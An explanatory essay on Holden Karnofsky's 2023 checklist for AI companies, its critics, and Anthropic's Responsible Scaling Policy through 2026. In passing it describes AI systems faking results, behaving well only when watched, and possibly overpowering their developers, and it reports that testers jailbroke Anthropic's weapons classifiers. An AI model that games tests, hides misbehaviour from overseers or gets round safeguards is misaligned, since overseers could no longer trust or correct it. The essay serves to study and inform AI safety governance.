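# Holden Karnofsky's 2023 checklist for AI companies

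## What did Karnofsky ask AI companies to do, and why?

On 20 February 2023 Holden Karnofsky published *What AI companies can do today to help with the most important century* on his blog, Cold Takes. He also posted it on LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites with many readers who worry about AI risk. He did not call the post a checklist, but it lists things that leading AI developers could do to lower the risk that advanced AI causes a global catastrophe, with a short reason for each. He also named a few popular measures that he thought mattered less.

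When Karnofsky published the checklist, he was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker he had co-founded, now called Coefficient Giving. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is an affiliate, counts it among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk since 2015. Three days after the checklist, in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy to work on AI safety* (2023), he announced that he would step away for about three months, perhaps longer, to work directly on AI risk, starting with safety standards for AI companies. That July, in *Alexander Berger is Now Sole CEO of Open Philanthropy* (2023), he announced that his co-chief executive would run the organisation alone. He therefore published the checklist in his last weeks as a full-time funder, when he did not work for the companies he was advising. He now works at one of those companies, Anthropic, on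 its Responsible Scaling Policy, a published document that links safety measures to the abilities of the company's models.

Karnofsky addressed companies that advance the state of the art in AI, or that could have a large say in how people end up using very powerful systems. He wrote that he could name more than one company that had made a serious effort at each item, beyond what profit called for, but he declined to name any because he did not want an argument about whom he had left out. His claim is plausible, but readers cannot check it.

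In his first footnote, Karnofsky disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic, had previously worked at OpenAI, and held equity in both. She is Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder. He did not give her position in the footnote, but did so a month later in a comment under his leave announcement. He added that she had pledged 80% of her Anthropic equity to charity, though the pledge was not legally binding, and had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. Open Philanthropy (2017), explaining a $30 million grant to OpenAI, reported that Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, that he was engaged to Amodei, and that he shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, one of them her brother Dario.

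Most of the items would cost an AI company money or slow it down, so they are hard to read as a favour to Anthropic. The exception is the item on commercial success, which gives a safety-minded company a public-spirited reason to stay at the frontier of AI development.

### The race through the minefield

The checklist is based on an argument that Karnofsky (2022) had set out two months earlier, on 22 December, in *Racing through a minefield*. The argument starts with transformative AI, meaning AI that can speed up science and technology enough to change the world radically. Karnofsky thought it more likely than not that such AI would arrive within the century, and in the checklist he put the chance that it would arrive within ten years at 10% or more. The argument then turns to misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues aims its developers did not intend. A capable enough system of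 this kind, or enough copies of one, might overpower the people who built it.

A company close to building something like this may cause the catastrophe itself if it rushes, but if it waits, a less careful developer may get there first and cause the same catastrophe. Karnofsky compares this to a race across a minefield in which a single mine endangers all the runners, so a careful runner gains nothing by being slow if a reckless one is ahead.

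Karnofsky divided the companies and governments racing to build powerful AI into cautious actors, who take the risk of misaligned AI seriously, and incautious actors, who do not. He hoped the cautious actors would together always have enough power to contain the others, by keeping them from deploying misaligned systems or by stopping those systems before they do irreparable damage. Containment may itself require powerful AI, for instance to find and patch security holes before a hostile system exploits them. So Karnofsky did not simply advise cautious companies to stop. If they all left the field, he expected incautious actors to end up with the stronger systems.

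Karnofsky wrote in a footnote that a careful company should, in principle, deploy when the risk of holding back is greater than the risk of going forward. He admitted there that both risks are hard to estimate and that any developer will be tempted to think its own systems safer than its rivals'. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument. Two companies can each sincerely believe they are the cautious one, conclude that they must stay ahead of the other, and produce the race that both wanted to avoid.

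The dilemma would be milder if people could measure the danger, but Karnofsky doubted that they could, because of how AI training works. A system attempts a task, and the training process reinforces whatever scored well. Suppose engineers find that a system asked to make a website faster sometimes fakes the loading times. They penalise the cheating and afterwards see less of it. *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, an earlier post in Karnofsky's series, gave three possible explanations: the system may have become more honest, become better at cheating, or learned to predict when people would catch it and to behave well only in those cases.

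He named this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who looked clean for years because he hid his doping so well. A related difficulty, the King Lear problem, is that developers run every test while they can still retrain the system or switch it off, but they need to know how it would act once they no longer could. The name refers to Lear's daughters, who acted devoted to him until he gave the kingdom away.

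None of this proves that training hides bad behaviour. In *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, from January 2023, Karnofsky wrote that his case was not "anywhere near watertight" and that ordinary training might work as intended. The checklist depends only on the weaker claim that a company cannot rule out the danger by watching its product behave well.

That claim also explains why ordinary commercial incentives are inadequate. Customers punish faults they can see, so a company will pay to remove those. If training only hides a fault, the company can sell the product even though the risk remains. The market also under-rewards protection against theft, since a normal business needs to keep out criminals but seldom a foreign intelligence service. And a company that slows down bears the whole commercial cost, while everyone benefits, including its competitors.

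In the January post, Karnofsky imagined a conversation inside an AI company. One person proposes lobbying the government to regulate all developers at once, then asks for security strong enough to stop a state, and finally asks for more of the budget to go to speculative safety research. The other replies each time that the company has to stay ahead. Each reply is commercially reasonable, but together they are disastrous. Karnofsky thought the situation would be nerve-wracking even if making a system safe took only about 10% more effort, because so many developers could decide to skip that effort.

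### The items on the list

He began with alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems behave as intended, even when they could get away with not doing so. Companies should hire for safety teams, give those teams real power, and encourage their best flexible researchers to work on the problem. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, published ten days before the checklist, he had described what such research might produce: ways of reading a system's internal workings directly, systems with deliberately limited knowledge or ambitions, and arrangements in which AI systems check one another. He also wanted companies to research misuse and how dangerous current systems are, and to work with outside safety researchers as well as their own staff. He conceded that such collaboration could be awkward to arrange, but expected a company that cared about it to find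 a way.

Karnofsky next asked AI companies for stronger security than their business requires. Training an AI system produces its model weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who copies them has in effect copied the system. A theft would quickly undo the minefield strategy, because an incautious actor would then have whatever the cautious one had built. Karnofsky warned that adequate protection could take years to develop, so he suggested hiring some people to experiment with exotic set-ups that nobody needs yet, alongside those who handle everyday threats.

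The item with the most lasting influence was standards and monitoring: agreed tests for dangerous AI, required responses to the results, and some way of checking that developers comply. Karnofsky offered a fill-in-the-blank template in which a company declares that a system is dangerous if it can do some stated thing, and that the company will take some stated precaution if it sees this. People in the field now call this kind of promise an if-then commitment.

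Karnofsky outlined how voluntary standards could become law. The leading companies would bind themselves first, and new companies would feel pressure to follow because staff and investors would dislike a refusal. Governments would later write similar rules into regulation and treaties. They would also watch for projects that use huge amounts of computing power without disclosing whether they meet the standards, much as the United States watches for signs of foreign nuclear weapons programmes. The early steps need only a few willing companies, but the last ones need states to agree and to enforce, which is a lot to expect from a voluntary start. Karnofsky argued that even an imperfect regime would help, because companies would have to do safety work to make a profit.

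He also asked companies to avoid needlessly hyping AI or speeding up the arrival of powerful AI, so that this work would have time to mature.

Most of the remaining items, starting with governance, prepare companies for a time when the safe decision would cost them money. The leaders of a standard corporation have legal duties to its shareholders, and Karnofsky worried that someone could sue a company for holding back a profitable system that carried a risk of global catastrophe. One remedy is to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors may legally weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. But shareholders can normally replace the directors, who can replace the chief executive, so leaders who are legally allowed to put humanity first could still lose their jobs for doing so. Karnofsky therefore raised control of the company as a separate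 issue, and pointed to OpenAI's structure at the time, in which a nonprofit controlled a for-profit company. He also wanted companies to choose executives and board members who could make such decisions well.

He thought it was not too early for companies to talk through specific crises, and he supplied the questions:

- In what circumstances would the company stop training more powerful models?
- If it came to believe that its models were very powerful and dangerous, whom would it tell, whose advice would it seek, and when and how would it go to the government?
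- When would extremely costly security become worth the price?
- If it had AI that could do most of what people can do, would it set that AI to work on safety research, or on building still more powerful AI?
- Who should lead on decisions like these, and which experts should the company consult?

The question about what to do with human-level AI matters most, given the argument above, because the case for having a careful company at the front of the race depends on how it uses its lead. If the company uses that lead only to get further ahead, it has just added another competitor to the race.

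Companies could also practise on smaller decisions they already face, such as whether to publish a research breakthrough, whether to release a product that may add to the hype, and which outside safety researchers should get access to a model, and how much. Karnofsky suggested advisory boards and internal task forces that would weigh the effects on the world as well as on the company. In the minefield post, he had contrasted this with two rules that require no such weighing: publishing everything, as a university would, and publishing nothing for fear of competitors. He expected early attempts to be clumsy, which is a fair reason to make them while mistakes do less harm.

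If a company shelves a lucrative model, employees and investors will ask what has happened to the value of their shares, and some may leak sensitive information. Karnofsky advised companies to choose employees and investors who are likely to support such a decision, and to explain to employees well beforehand what dangers might arise and how the company might respond. Public or internal commitments serve a similar purpose. He thought they should generally be non-binding, but that a promise already on record could still change a later decision.

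The last item is to succeed. A company that cannot raise money, recruit, or build cutting-edge systems will have little influence over how things go. In the February post on jobs, Karnofsky had listed what a careful leading company could do: test for signs of danger and warn the world, buy out rivals or make deals with them in return for a say over what they deploy, and lobby for enforced standards. He gave success little space in the checklist because he expected companies to pursue it anyway and claimed no special insight into how. He called balancing caution and success a tightrope, but offered no rule for how much caution a company may trade for how much success. Without such a rule, a company can use this item to excuse neglecting any of the others.

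### Measures he ranked lower

Karnofsky also listed some practices that companies present as benefiting society but that he was "less excited about". One was restricting models so that people cannot use them to make pornography or misleading text and images. He supported some versions of this but did not think it did much about the risks that concerned him. He suggested that the hype from publicly demonstrating a model's abilities could be more dangerous than the direct harms. Another was urging governments to pay more attention to AI, which he generally advised companies against.

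He was even less enthusiastic about open release, which means making models as widely available as possible, sometimes to the point of letting anyone download them. He thought it could add to hype and make safety standards harder to enforce. He also worried that AI might one day be more powerful than nuclear weapons, in which case giving everyone access as soon as possible would be a poor guiding principle.

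The post exists in two versions that differ on open release. In the LessWrong copy, dated 20 February 2023, and the EA Forum copy, Karnofsky described open release as mostly "negative (or at best neutral)" for the risks he cared most about. The current text on Cold Takes is milder. In it, he does not tend to think open release is "highly beneficial" for those risks, and allows that it could do good in other ways. He also limited his objection to universal access to "the long run", and the introduction no longer includes open-sourcing in its list of measures he doubts. The forum copies presumably preserve the original. The Cold Takes page has no note on when or why he made the change.

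Karnofsky's forum wording implies that a company that publishes its model weights is probably doing harm, while his blog wording implies only that he thinks people overrate the benefits of publishing them. The milder blog wording is closer to what Open Philanthropy wrote about OpenAI in 2017, that distributing AI broadly might turn out to be a promising way to reduce risk and that the opposite might also turn out to be true.

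### Could profit alone explain it?

Near the end of the piece, Karnofsky shared a question he often asks himself when a company presents a decision as good for humanity: "Could this same decision be justified by just wanting to commercialize successfully?"

His example is training a model not to use toxic language or behave chaotically. A chatbot that insults its users brings bad publicity and loses customers, so a company would fix it even if nobody there had thought about catastrophe. The fault is also comparatively easy to test for. In the January post, he imagined observers taking fixes like this as proof that market incentives are enough to make AI safe. The fixes do improve the product for users, but a system that had learned to conceal its aims could pass the same tests.

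If the answer is yes, an outsider has learned nothing about how the company would act when safety and profit diverge. The company may still be acting in good faith, since a sincere company would train out toxic language too. The answers vary across Karnofsky's own list. Profit explains the pursuit of commercial success, but it is much harder to explain by profit why a company would build security strong enough to stop a state well before any customer demands it. Alignment research falls somewhere between, because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell.

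Companies may do safety work to get good press, to recruit, or to keep their employees happy. All of these help the business, so Karnofsky's question, strictly applied, would discount nearly everything on the list. He responded in a footnote that safety work can bring those rewards only if enough people care about AI risk, and he thought this was "a big deal" whatever the company's motives. He also hoped that if more people were concerned about the risks and understood what reduces them, companies might do more good things and fewer dangerous ones. Understanding matters because worried people who cannot tell a safer chatbot from a more polite one will reward a company for either.

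## Which advice was disputed, and how good are the arguments?

The checklist drew little debate when it appeared. By 2025 it had 38 points and three comments on LessWrong, including Karnofsky's reply to a critic, and the EA Forum copy had eight comments. TYPE III AUDIO, which publishes audio versions of essays, also includes it among the readings for the governance course of AI Safety Fundamentals, a programme for newcomers to the field.

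A handful of comments cannot show what informed people thought of the advice, but a survey from the same spring gives some idea. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to rate 50 statements about what leading AI companies should do, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them responded, and 25 of those worked at AI companies. Several of the statements come close to Karnofsky's advice:

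| What companies should do | Agree (strongly or somewhat) | Strongly agree | Disagree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 98.0% | 86.3% | 0% |
| Have a significant share of staff work on safety rather than capabilities | 96.1% | 72.5% | 0% |
| Pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 92.2% | 74.5% | 3.9% |
| Build security that eventually matches or exceeds that of intelligence agencies | 88.2% | 58.8% | 5.9% |
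| Avoid releasing powerful models in ways likely to create hype | 86.3% | 33.3% | 2.0% |
| Keep powerful models closed unless they can show that open release is safe enough | 84.3% | 56.9% | 13.7% |
| Notify a government before deploying powerful models | 72.5% | 25.5% | 9.8% |

The high totals are weaker evidence of support than they seem. Average agreement across all 50 statements was 85.2%, so 86.3% for avoiding hype is ordinary. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised agreement, and acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew when choosing whom to survey. Karnofsky was himself a respondent. The differences between statements are more informative, and support for the advice on hype looks weak by comparison because only a third of respondents strongly agreed with it, although just one disagreed.

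The survey's statement on hype is also less demanding than Karnofsky's advice. Its examples of hype are overstating results and announcing models in attention-grabbing ways. A company could avoid both and still release its strongest models as fast as it could build them.

### The case against hype and acceleration

Karnofsky thought the world would be better off if transformative AI took longer to arrive. He hoped awareness of the risks would grow with time, and he thought alignment research, security and standards were at a very early stage. He also worried that too much investment too quickly would fund many incautious companies racing each other. His default view was that the fewer flashy demonstrations and breakthrough papers a company put out, the better, though he granted that companies need some publicity to recruit and raise funds.

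In a comment on the EA Forum, Karnofsky wrote that even the products OpenAI had released so far posed risks through hype and acceleration. He acknowledged that this was an unusual standard to hold a company to, but thought it was appropriate here. He called his overall view a best guess and did not think the matter clear-cut.

Some people told Karnofsky it was too late to avoid hype, since AI was already getting so much attention and investment. He replied that people forget quickly once a media cycle ends, and that investment still had plenty of room to rise. He turned out to be wrong about attention. Within three months the US vice president had invited the heads of leading AI companies to the White House to discuss the risks, and AI stayed in the news. His point about investment held up and matters more, because as long as investment has room to grow, hype can add to it. But neither point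 shows how much difference one company's restraint would have made.

Others argued that hype does some good because it shows society what is coming. Karnofsky expected people to take the wrong lesson. He thought they would grasp that AI is powerful and frightening more easily than they would grasp the risk of misalignment, and would conclude that people like themselves had better build it first. He did not count on visible failures to correct this, because companies could patch the symptoms. He also doubted that society could adapt to problems as they came up, because he expected things to move fast once AI became powerful enough.

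The White House meeting is some evidence against him, since it took a wave of product releases to get senior politicians to notice the risks. But their attention did not lead to much caution. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview on the careers charity's podcast, he rated humanity's handling of AI at "probably pretty close to a 0" out of 10, because companies were simply racing to build it. He is not a neutral judge of his own prediction, but few people would deny that AI development was hurried in the years after 2023.

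### Three reasons to hurry

In a footnote to the checklist, Karnofsky listed arguments for developing powerful AI sooner. One is that someone who is fairly content with today's balance of power between countries, and expects it to get worse, may want transformative AI to arrive before the wrong government can take the lead.

Another is hardware overhang, the idea that computing power keeps accumulating during a delay, so that AI has a more sudden effect when it arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the computing power available for AI triples every year and that each copy of a given system always needs the same amount. After a five-year delay, a developer that could have started with 1,000 copies starts with 243,000 (3⁵ times as many), and people have much less time to notice problems while there are still few copies.

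The size of the overhang depends on the cause of the delay. If companies stop training new models while chip factories expand as before, the full factor of 243 applies. But the delay Karnofsky wanted would come largely from less hype and investment, which would also slow chip purchases. If computing power grew by 50% a year instead of tripling, five years of delay would multiply the number of copies by about 7.6.

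More copies are not always worse, either. Karnofsky's later post *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* suggests that keeping AI systems aligned would be difficult if the number of roughly human-level systems grew rapidly, but easier than if each system's abilities did. If developers had spent the five years learning to make such systems safe, 243,000 copies could do a great deal of safety research, but the overhang would make things worse if developers had wasted that time.

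Karnofsky did not rebut either argument directly. He replied that transformative AI might come within ten years and that most of the preparations had barely begun. This reply is stronger than it looks, because realistic delays are also short on that schedule. A one-year delay gives a factor of 3, and the balance of power between countries seldom shifts much in a year.

The remaining argument is that a careful company may have to speed things up to win. Karnofsky accepted this as valid, and in the playbook post he suggested that such a company could limit the damage by releasing nothing more advanced than its rivals had already released, and still make large profits. Schuett and colleagues had asked about a looser version of this rule, that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones. Of the 37 people who answered, 16.2% disagreed, a higher share than for any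 of their other statements. Karnofsky hoped a careful company might get several months ahead and use the lead for safety research, but under his rule it would have to pay for that lead without selling the models that put it ahead.

### What would anyone have done with the extra time?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and Karnofsky's brother-in-law, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that 2023 was too early to slow the improvement of AI models because nobody could have used the time well. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. He wrote that trying to learn about alignment from them was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now favours slowing down because researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and he thinks an extra year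 or two could therefore greatly reduce the risk.

He was writing about proposals to pause or slow AI, and linked to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Karnofsky had asked only that companies avoid needless hype and acceleration, but even that advice loses much of its point if extra time was worthless in 2023.

A hypothetical timetable illustrates the best version of Amodei's argument. If models worth studying arrive in year three and dangerous ones in year six, researchers have three years to study capable models before the dangerous ones arrive. A one-year pause at the start would delay both dates and still leave three years, whereas a one-year pause in year four would delay only the dangerous models and leave four years. The early pause would therefore achieve nothing if only experiments on capable models count.

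Karnofsky also wanted the time for strengthening security, drafting standards and explaining the risks to the public, none of which requires a deceptive model. A company can start on strong security before it has anything worth stealing. Amodei himself says that slowing down now would give society more time to deliberate about how people use AI, and slowing down in 2023 would have done the same.

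Hype could also shorten the useful years later. Money invested in 2023 pays for rivals and data centres that still exist in 2026, when a careful company might want to slow down. Amodei's plan shows how hard that is. Anthropic can carry out the first step alone, but the second requires the other leading companies in democratic countries to agree, and the third requires authoritarian governments to agree. Fewer and poorer competitors would have made the second and third steps easier to arrange.

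Amodei has the stronger argument on alignment research. Karnofsky said in the 2025 interview that safety researchers could now do concrete work with clear feedback, for instance by training deceptive models and testing ways to detect them. Karnofsky's case for more time in 2023 still holds for security, standards and public understanding. Amodei was also running one of the companies that a slowdown in 2023 would have held back, which is a reason to scrutinize his claim that it would have been pointless.

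### Should the companies simply stop?

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued on the EA Forum that the checklist left out the obvious option, which was for AI companies to "shut down their AI research" and "do something else," perhaps for the next few centuries. He wanted a moral stigma against AI research strong enough to make investing in AI companies or working for them taboo. He believed that such stigma had halted or slowed other fields before, and he did not expect regulation or polite persuasion to stop AI research. Another commenter doubted that stigma could compete with the market, given that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months.

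The reply to Miller was that a reliable, worldwide way to slow or stop AI would be worth considering, but that advising particular companies to shut down was not a promising step towards it. As in the minefield argument, partial success could be worse than none if it held back only the relatively cautious companies.

Karnofsky defended this position at length in the 2025 interview, by which time he worked at Anthropic. He mostly disagrees with the many people worried about AI who see the race as a coordination problem, in which every company would like to go slower but dares not do so alone. If they were right, each company that raced would be part of the problem. Karnofsky thinks too many of the people building AI do not want to slow down at all. Some do not believe in the risks, and others may accept them for a chance at enormous success. If Anthropic quit, he expects these people would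 celebrate and hire more easily. Even if everyone who shared his concerns left the field, he expects progress would slow only slightly. He would like AI to move slower, all else equal, but thinks their leaving would do harm on balance.

All of this depends on a guess about how others would react, and Karnofsky has a large financial stake in the answer through his wife. The guess is plausible for a single company, but it is less convincing as a response to Miller's proposal to shame the whole industry, including incautious companies. Karnofsky's plan for standards relies on a milder form of the same pressure. If the threat of a bad reputation can push reluctant companies to adopt standards, it might also push some of them to slow down.

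Closing down is a much greater sacrifice than adopting a safety standard, though. A company can adopt a standard and stay in business, so modest pressure may be enough. The people most willing to give up the whole business are those who already believe in the danger. Miller's campaign would therefore probably empty the careful companies first, unless it could also persuade people who think the danger is imaginary.

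### Should governments pay more attention?

On LessWrong, Sam Ward agreed with almost everything in the checklist but disputed the advice against urging governments to pay attention to AI. He argued that governments have at least some incentive to look after the public, whereas companies have a long record of ignoring the harm they do to others, from the East India Company in Bengal to modern tobacco and oil firms. He thought a few well-meaning companies might govern themselves better, but he did not expect that to be reliable or to spread. Karnofsky replied that there was some truth in this, but that premature government involvement also had big downsides. Another commenter, Noosphere89, thought government work was very important but so intractable that people should leave it alone.

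Karnofsky gave his reasons in a follow-up post on governments, published on 24 February 2023. He argued that nobody yet knew much about what the crucial situations would look like, and that governments find it harder than companies to drop rules that have stopped making sense. He also feared that governments leaned too far towards what he called the "competition frame", the view that the main thing is to build powerful AI before other countries do. He wanted more of the "caution frame", the view that a furious race could leave everyone worse off. A government that became interested in AI because of the competition frame might spend heavily on making it more powerful.

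Karnofsky's suggestions for governments were therefore modest. He thought they should hold off on premature action, including more research into making AI capable, and should hire and train people who understand the most serious risks. They could find out how far other countries had got with AI, partly to avoid racing against an imaginary rival. He also wanted them to help AI companies with security, or even enforce it, and to fund alignment research through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Those two agencies together spend more than $10 billion a year.

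A government can't do any of this without paying attention to AI. Karnofsky's real objection was to early commitments, and the checklist would have been clearer if it had said so. On that reading, his view was close to Ward's. Karnofsky's plan for standards ended in regulation, and in 2025 he said he saw no way to reduce the risk to a low level without government policy playing an important role.

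His position is weakest on timing. He told companies to start on security early because it could take years, but laws can take years too. If transformative AI might arrive as soon as he feared, a government that waited until it understood the situation might not have laws ready when it needed them. Staff at AI companies were also less supportive than other experts of involving governments. They rated the statement about notifying a government before deployment 0.5 on average on the survey's scale from −2 to 2, compared with 1.5 among academics and 1.0 in civil society, although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

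### How would a careful company know when to stop?

A reader of an earlier post in Karnofsky's series raised the hardest problem. Karnofsky had imagined a company with a lead of several months switching its money, best people and AI systems to safety research. The reader asked how such a company would know when to switch, and feared that every AI company would present itself as the careful one. The reply in the thread was that people who think constantly about the risks should in theory be able to decide sensibly, but that in practice there was much to do to make a pause more likely, including work on standards and the measures in the checklist.

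Karnofsky was more worried about helping AI companies in the playbook post. He wrote that AI companies can do almost unlimited harm, and that it is hard to get a reliable signal that the leaders of any given company won't. Until AI is dangerous enough to threaten humanity, he argued, there is nearly always a case for moving as fast as possible and raising money now, to stay relevant and do good later. Anyone who helps a company stay in the race needs to have judged its leaders well, and he saw no failsafe way to do that. He thought the conventional wisdom about which companies were better had some value, but he still called helping AI companies the trickiest of the post's recommendations and the most likely to backfire.

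That is a serious concession, because the argument for one more year of speed can sound as reasonable to a sincere leader as to a cynical one, every time it is made. The obvious remedy is to decide in advance when to stop, before stopping requires any sacrifice. In the survey, 92.2% of respondents agreed that companies should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". But nobody had yet said what would count as sufficient, and Schuett and colleagues listed what companies should do when they find such capabilities as an open question.

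## What happened when companies made public safety commitments?

A promise to stop building a dangerous model helps only if the company keeps it when stopping would hurt its business, and Karnofsky's post was mixed on whether companies would do so. He advised companies to state how they would decide that a model was too dangerous to keep building, but he thought such commitments should "generally be non-binding", because nobody can predict the future in enough detail to write good binding ones. In a passage on how safety standards might spread, he expected promises to have more force. Even if some people at a company wanted to deploy an unsafe system, he wrote, "it could be hard to pull this off" once the company had committed not to.

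A public safety commitment can restrain a company even if nobody can sue to enforce it, because a company that breaks its word may lose the trust of staff, customers and regulators. But the company can also rewrite a non-binding commitment, and if it can do so without losing much trust, the commitment doesn't restrain it.

Karnofsky's fill-in-the-blank template left companies plenty of room for judgement, but he thought it would help a lot if they just agreed in advance that certain evidence of safety was not good enough. He hoped peer pressure, regulation and treaties would follow.

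### Filling in the blanks

During 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, to turn the template into the Responsible Scaling Policy, or RSP. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a retrospective on LessWrong, Karnofsky says he hoped companies would set public safety targets that they would be embarrassed to miss. He also hoped that lawmakers could later require whatever practices had worked, and that people would come to agree on which abilities were dangerous. He says that a voluntary pause across the industry was never a core aim.

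METR's introduction to the idea included an escape clause. A company could keep building dangerous models if it thought its rivals' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying for regulation. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) in September 2023. The company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. A footnote allowed an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, traces how it changed. At first the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe.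 The second version of the policy extended it to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In October 2023 Karnofsky wrote that if it were up to him, the world would pause immediately. He supported RSPs because people who thought the danger was remote might still agree to pause under stated conditions, and he expected this wider agreement to lead to better regulation. He also wrote that regulation was necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than the rules companies set for themselves.

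Karnofsky gave a detailed example of such a commitment in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer published by the Carnegie Endowment. It concerns a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. If a model could advise that person well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the company could deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to steal the weights. A company that could not meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

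It is hard to find out whether a model can guide a novice through making a weapon. Ideally, researchers would give novices a laboratory and the model, and compare their success at making a weapon with that of a control group, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Most tests instead consist of questions about biology or chemistry, which are easier for a model than guiding someone through the whole process. A model that does badly probably cannot replace an expert adviser, but a good score does not show that it can. Karnofsky suggested leaving a buffer by starting safeguards when a model seems to be getting close to this ability.

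He again allowed for an escape clause, which this time would let a company drop its commitments if a developer that did not share them was close to building more capable models. He also warned that voluntary commitments alone were unlikely to keep risks low.

By then OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks. OpenAI's barred the company from deploying models whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, and from further developing models whose risk remained "critical". Google DeepMind had listed dangerous abilities and possible safeguards but had not yet matched the safeguards to the abilities. Sixteen companies had said they would have frameworks by the 2025 AI summit in France. By early 2026, Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic that had adopted one.

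### What happened when a model came close

Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Until May 2025, it released every model under ASL-2, which meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding against opportunistic theft of the model. It then released Claude Opus 4 under the stricter ASL-3.

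Anthropic feared that Claude Opus 4 could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its report *Activating ASL-3 Protections* (2025) explained that the company had not established that the model could do this. But Anthropic's policy called for stronger protections unless it could show that a model was well short of the capability threshold, and it decided to apply them without waiting for a firm answer.

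To prevent misuse, Anthropic added separate AI systems, called classifiers, that check users' requests and the model's answers for a narrow class of weapons-related content and block it. It also offered rewards to outsiders who found ways around them. The main targets were "universal jailbreaks", methods that repeatedly get a model to give long chains of dangerous advice. Anthropic did not try to stop people from extracting single facts easily found elsewhere.

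To prevent theft, it used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold them. The weights are so large that copying them under such a limit would take long enough for the security team to have time to notice. For example, if the weights were one terabyte and the limit were 10 megabytes per second, copying them would take almost 28 hours.

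Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models this resistant to jailbreaks without something like the RSP. The classifiers affected many teams with other priorities. Engineers had to run them cheaply, someone had to deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and partners selling access to the models had to apply the same rules. A public target helped get everyone to cooperate, though he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort.

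It is also unclear how much the safeguards would slow a serious attacker. One commenter on his post estimated that anyone could jailbreak any model for a particular question in about ten hours. The commenter based this partly on a test involving a chemical weapon, which the safeguards did not cover at the time. One of the testers replied that the testers had later got past the biological filters too, with about 40 person-hours of work, and that the weakness had since been fixed. That much work may deter a casual user, but it would not deter a group prepared to spend months on a weapon.

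Anthropic also narrowed the security standard in the month it took effect. According to its version history, a footnote amended on 14 May 2025 excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The earlier version had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Karnofsky later wrote that people had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled employees with authorised access, and that stopping them was unrealistic in the time available. The promise did produce real safeguards, but Anthropic adjusted the hardest part when the deadline came. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025) criticised the company as news of the launch broke.

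Nine months later, Anthropic still did not know whether it had needed ASL-3. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The company had also supported a long trial in a working laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

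Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone". It follows from the weakness in testing he described in 2024. It also undermines METR's escape clause, which relied on a company being able to announce that the danger was immediate. He now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent harm and late enough to persuade governments.

The same problem arose with AI that does AI research. Anthropic's threshold for further safeguards was a model that could fully replace an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do this, but admitted that the ability was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, it replaced that threshold with a higher one.

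### The 2026 rewrite

The higher threshold came with version 3.0 of the RSP, released on 24 February 2026. Karnofsky led the rewrite, having pushed for it since February 2025, a month after he joined Anthropic. The main changes were:

| | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the escape clause | No commitment to pause |
| Stopping states from stealing weights | Anthropic's own requirement for more capable models | A recommendation for the whole industry |
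| AI that does AI research | Extra safeguards once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Extra measures once a model can compress two years of AI progress into one |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards | Subject to the escape clause | Anthropic keeps them whatever rivals do |

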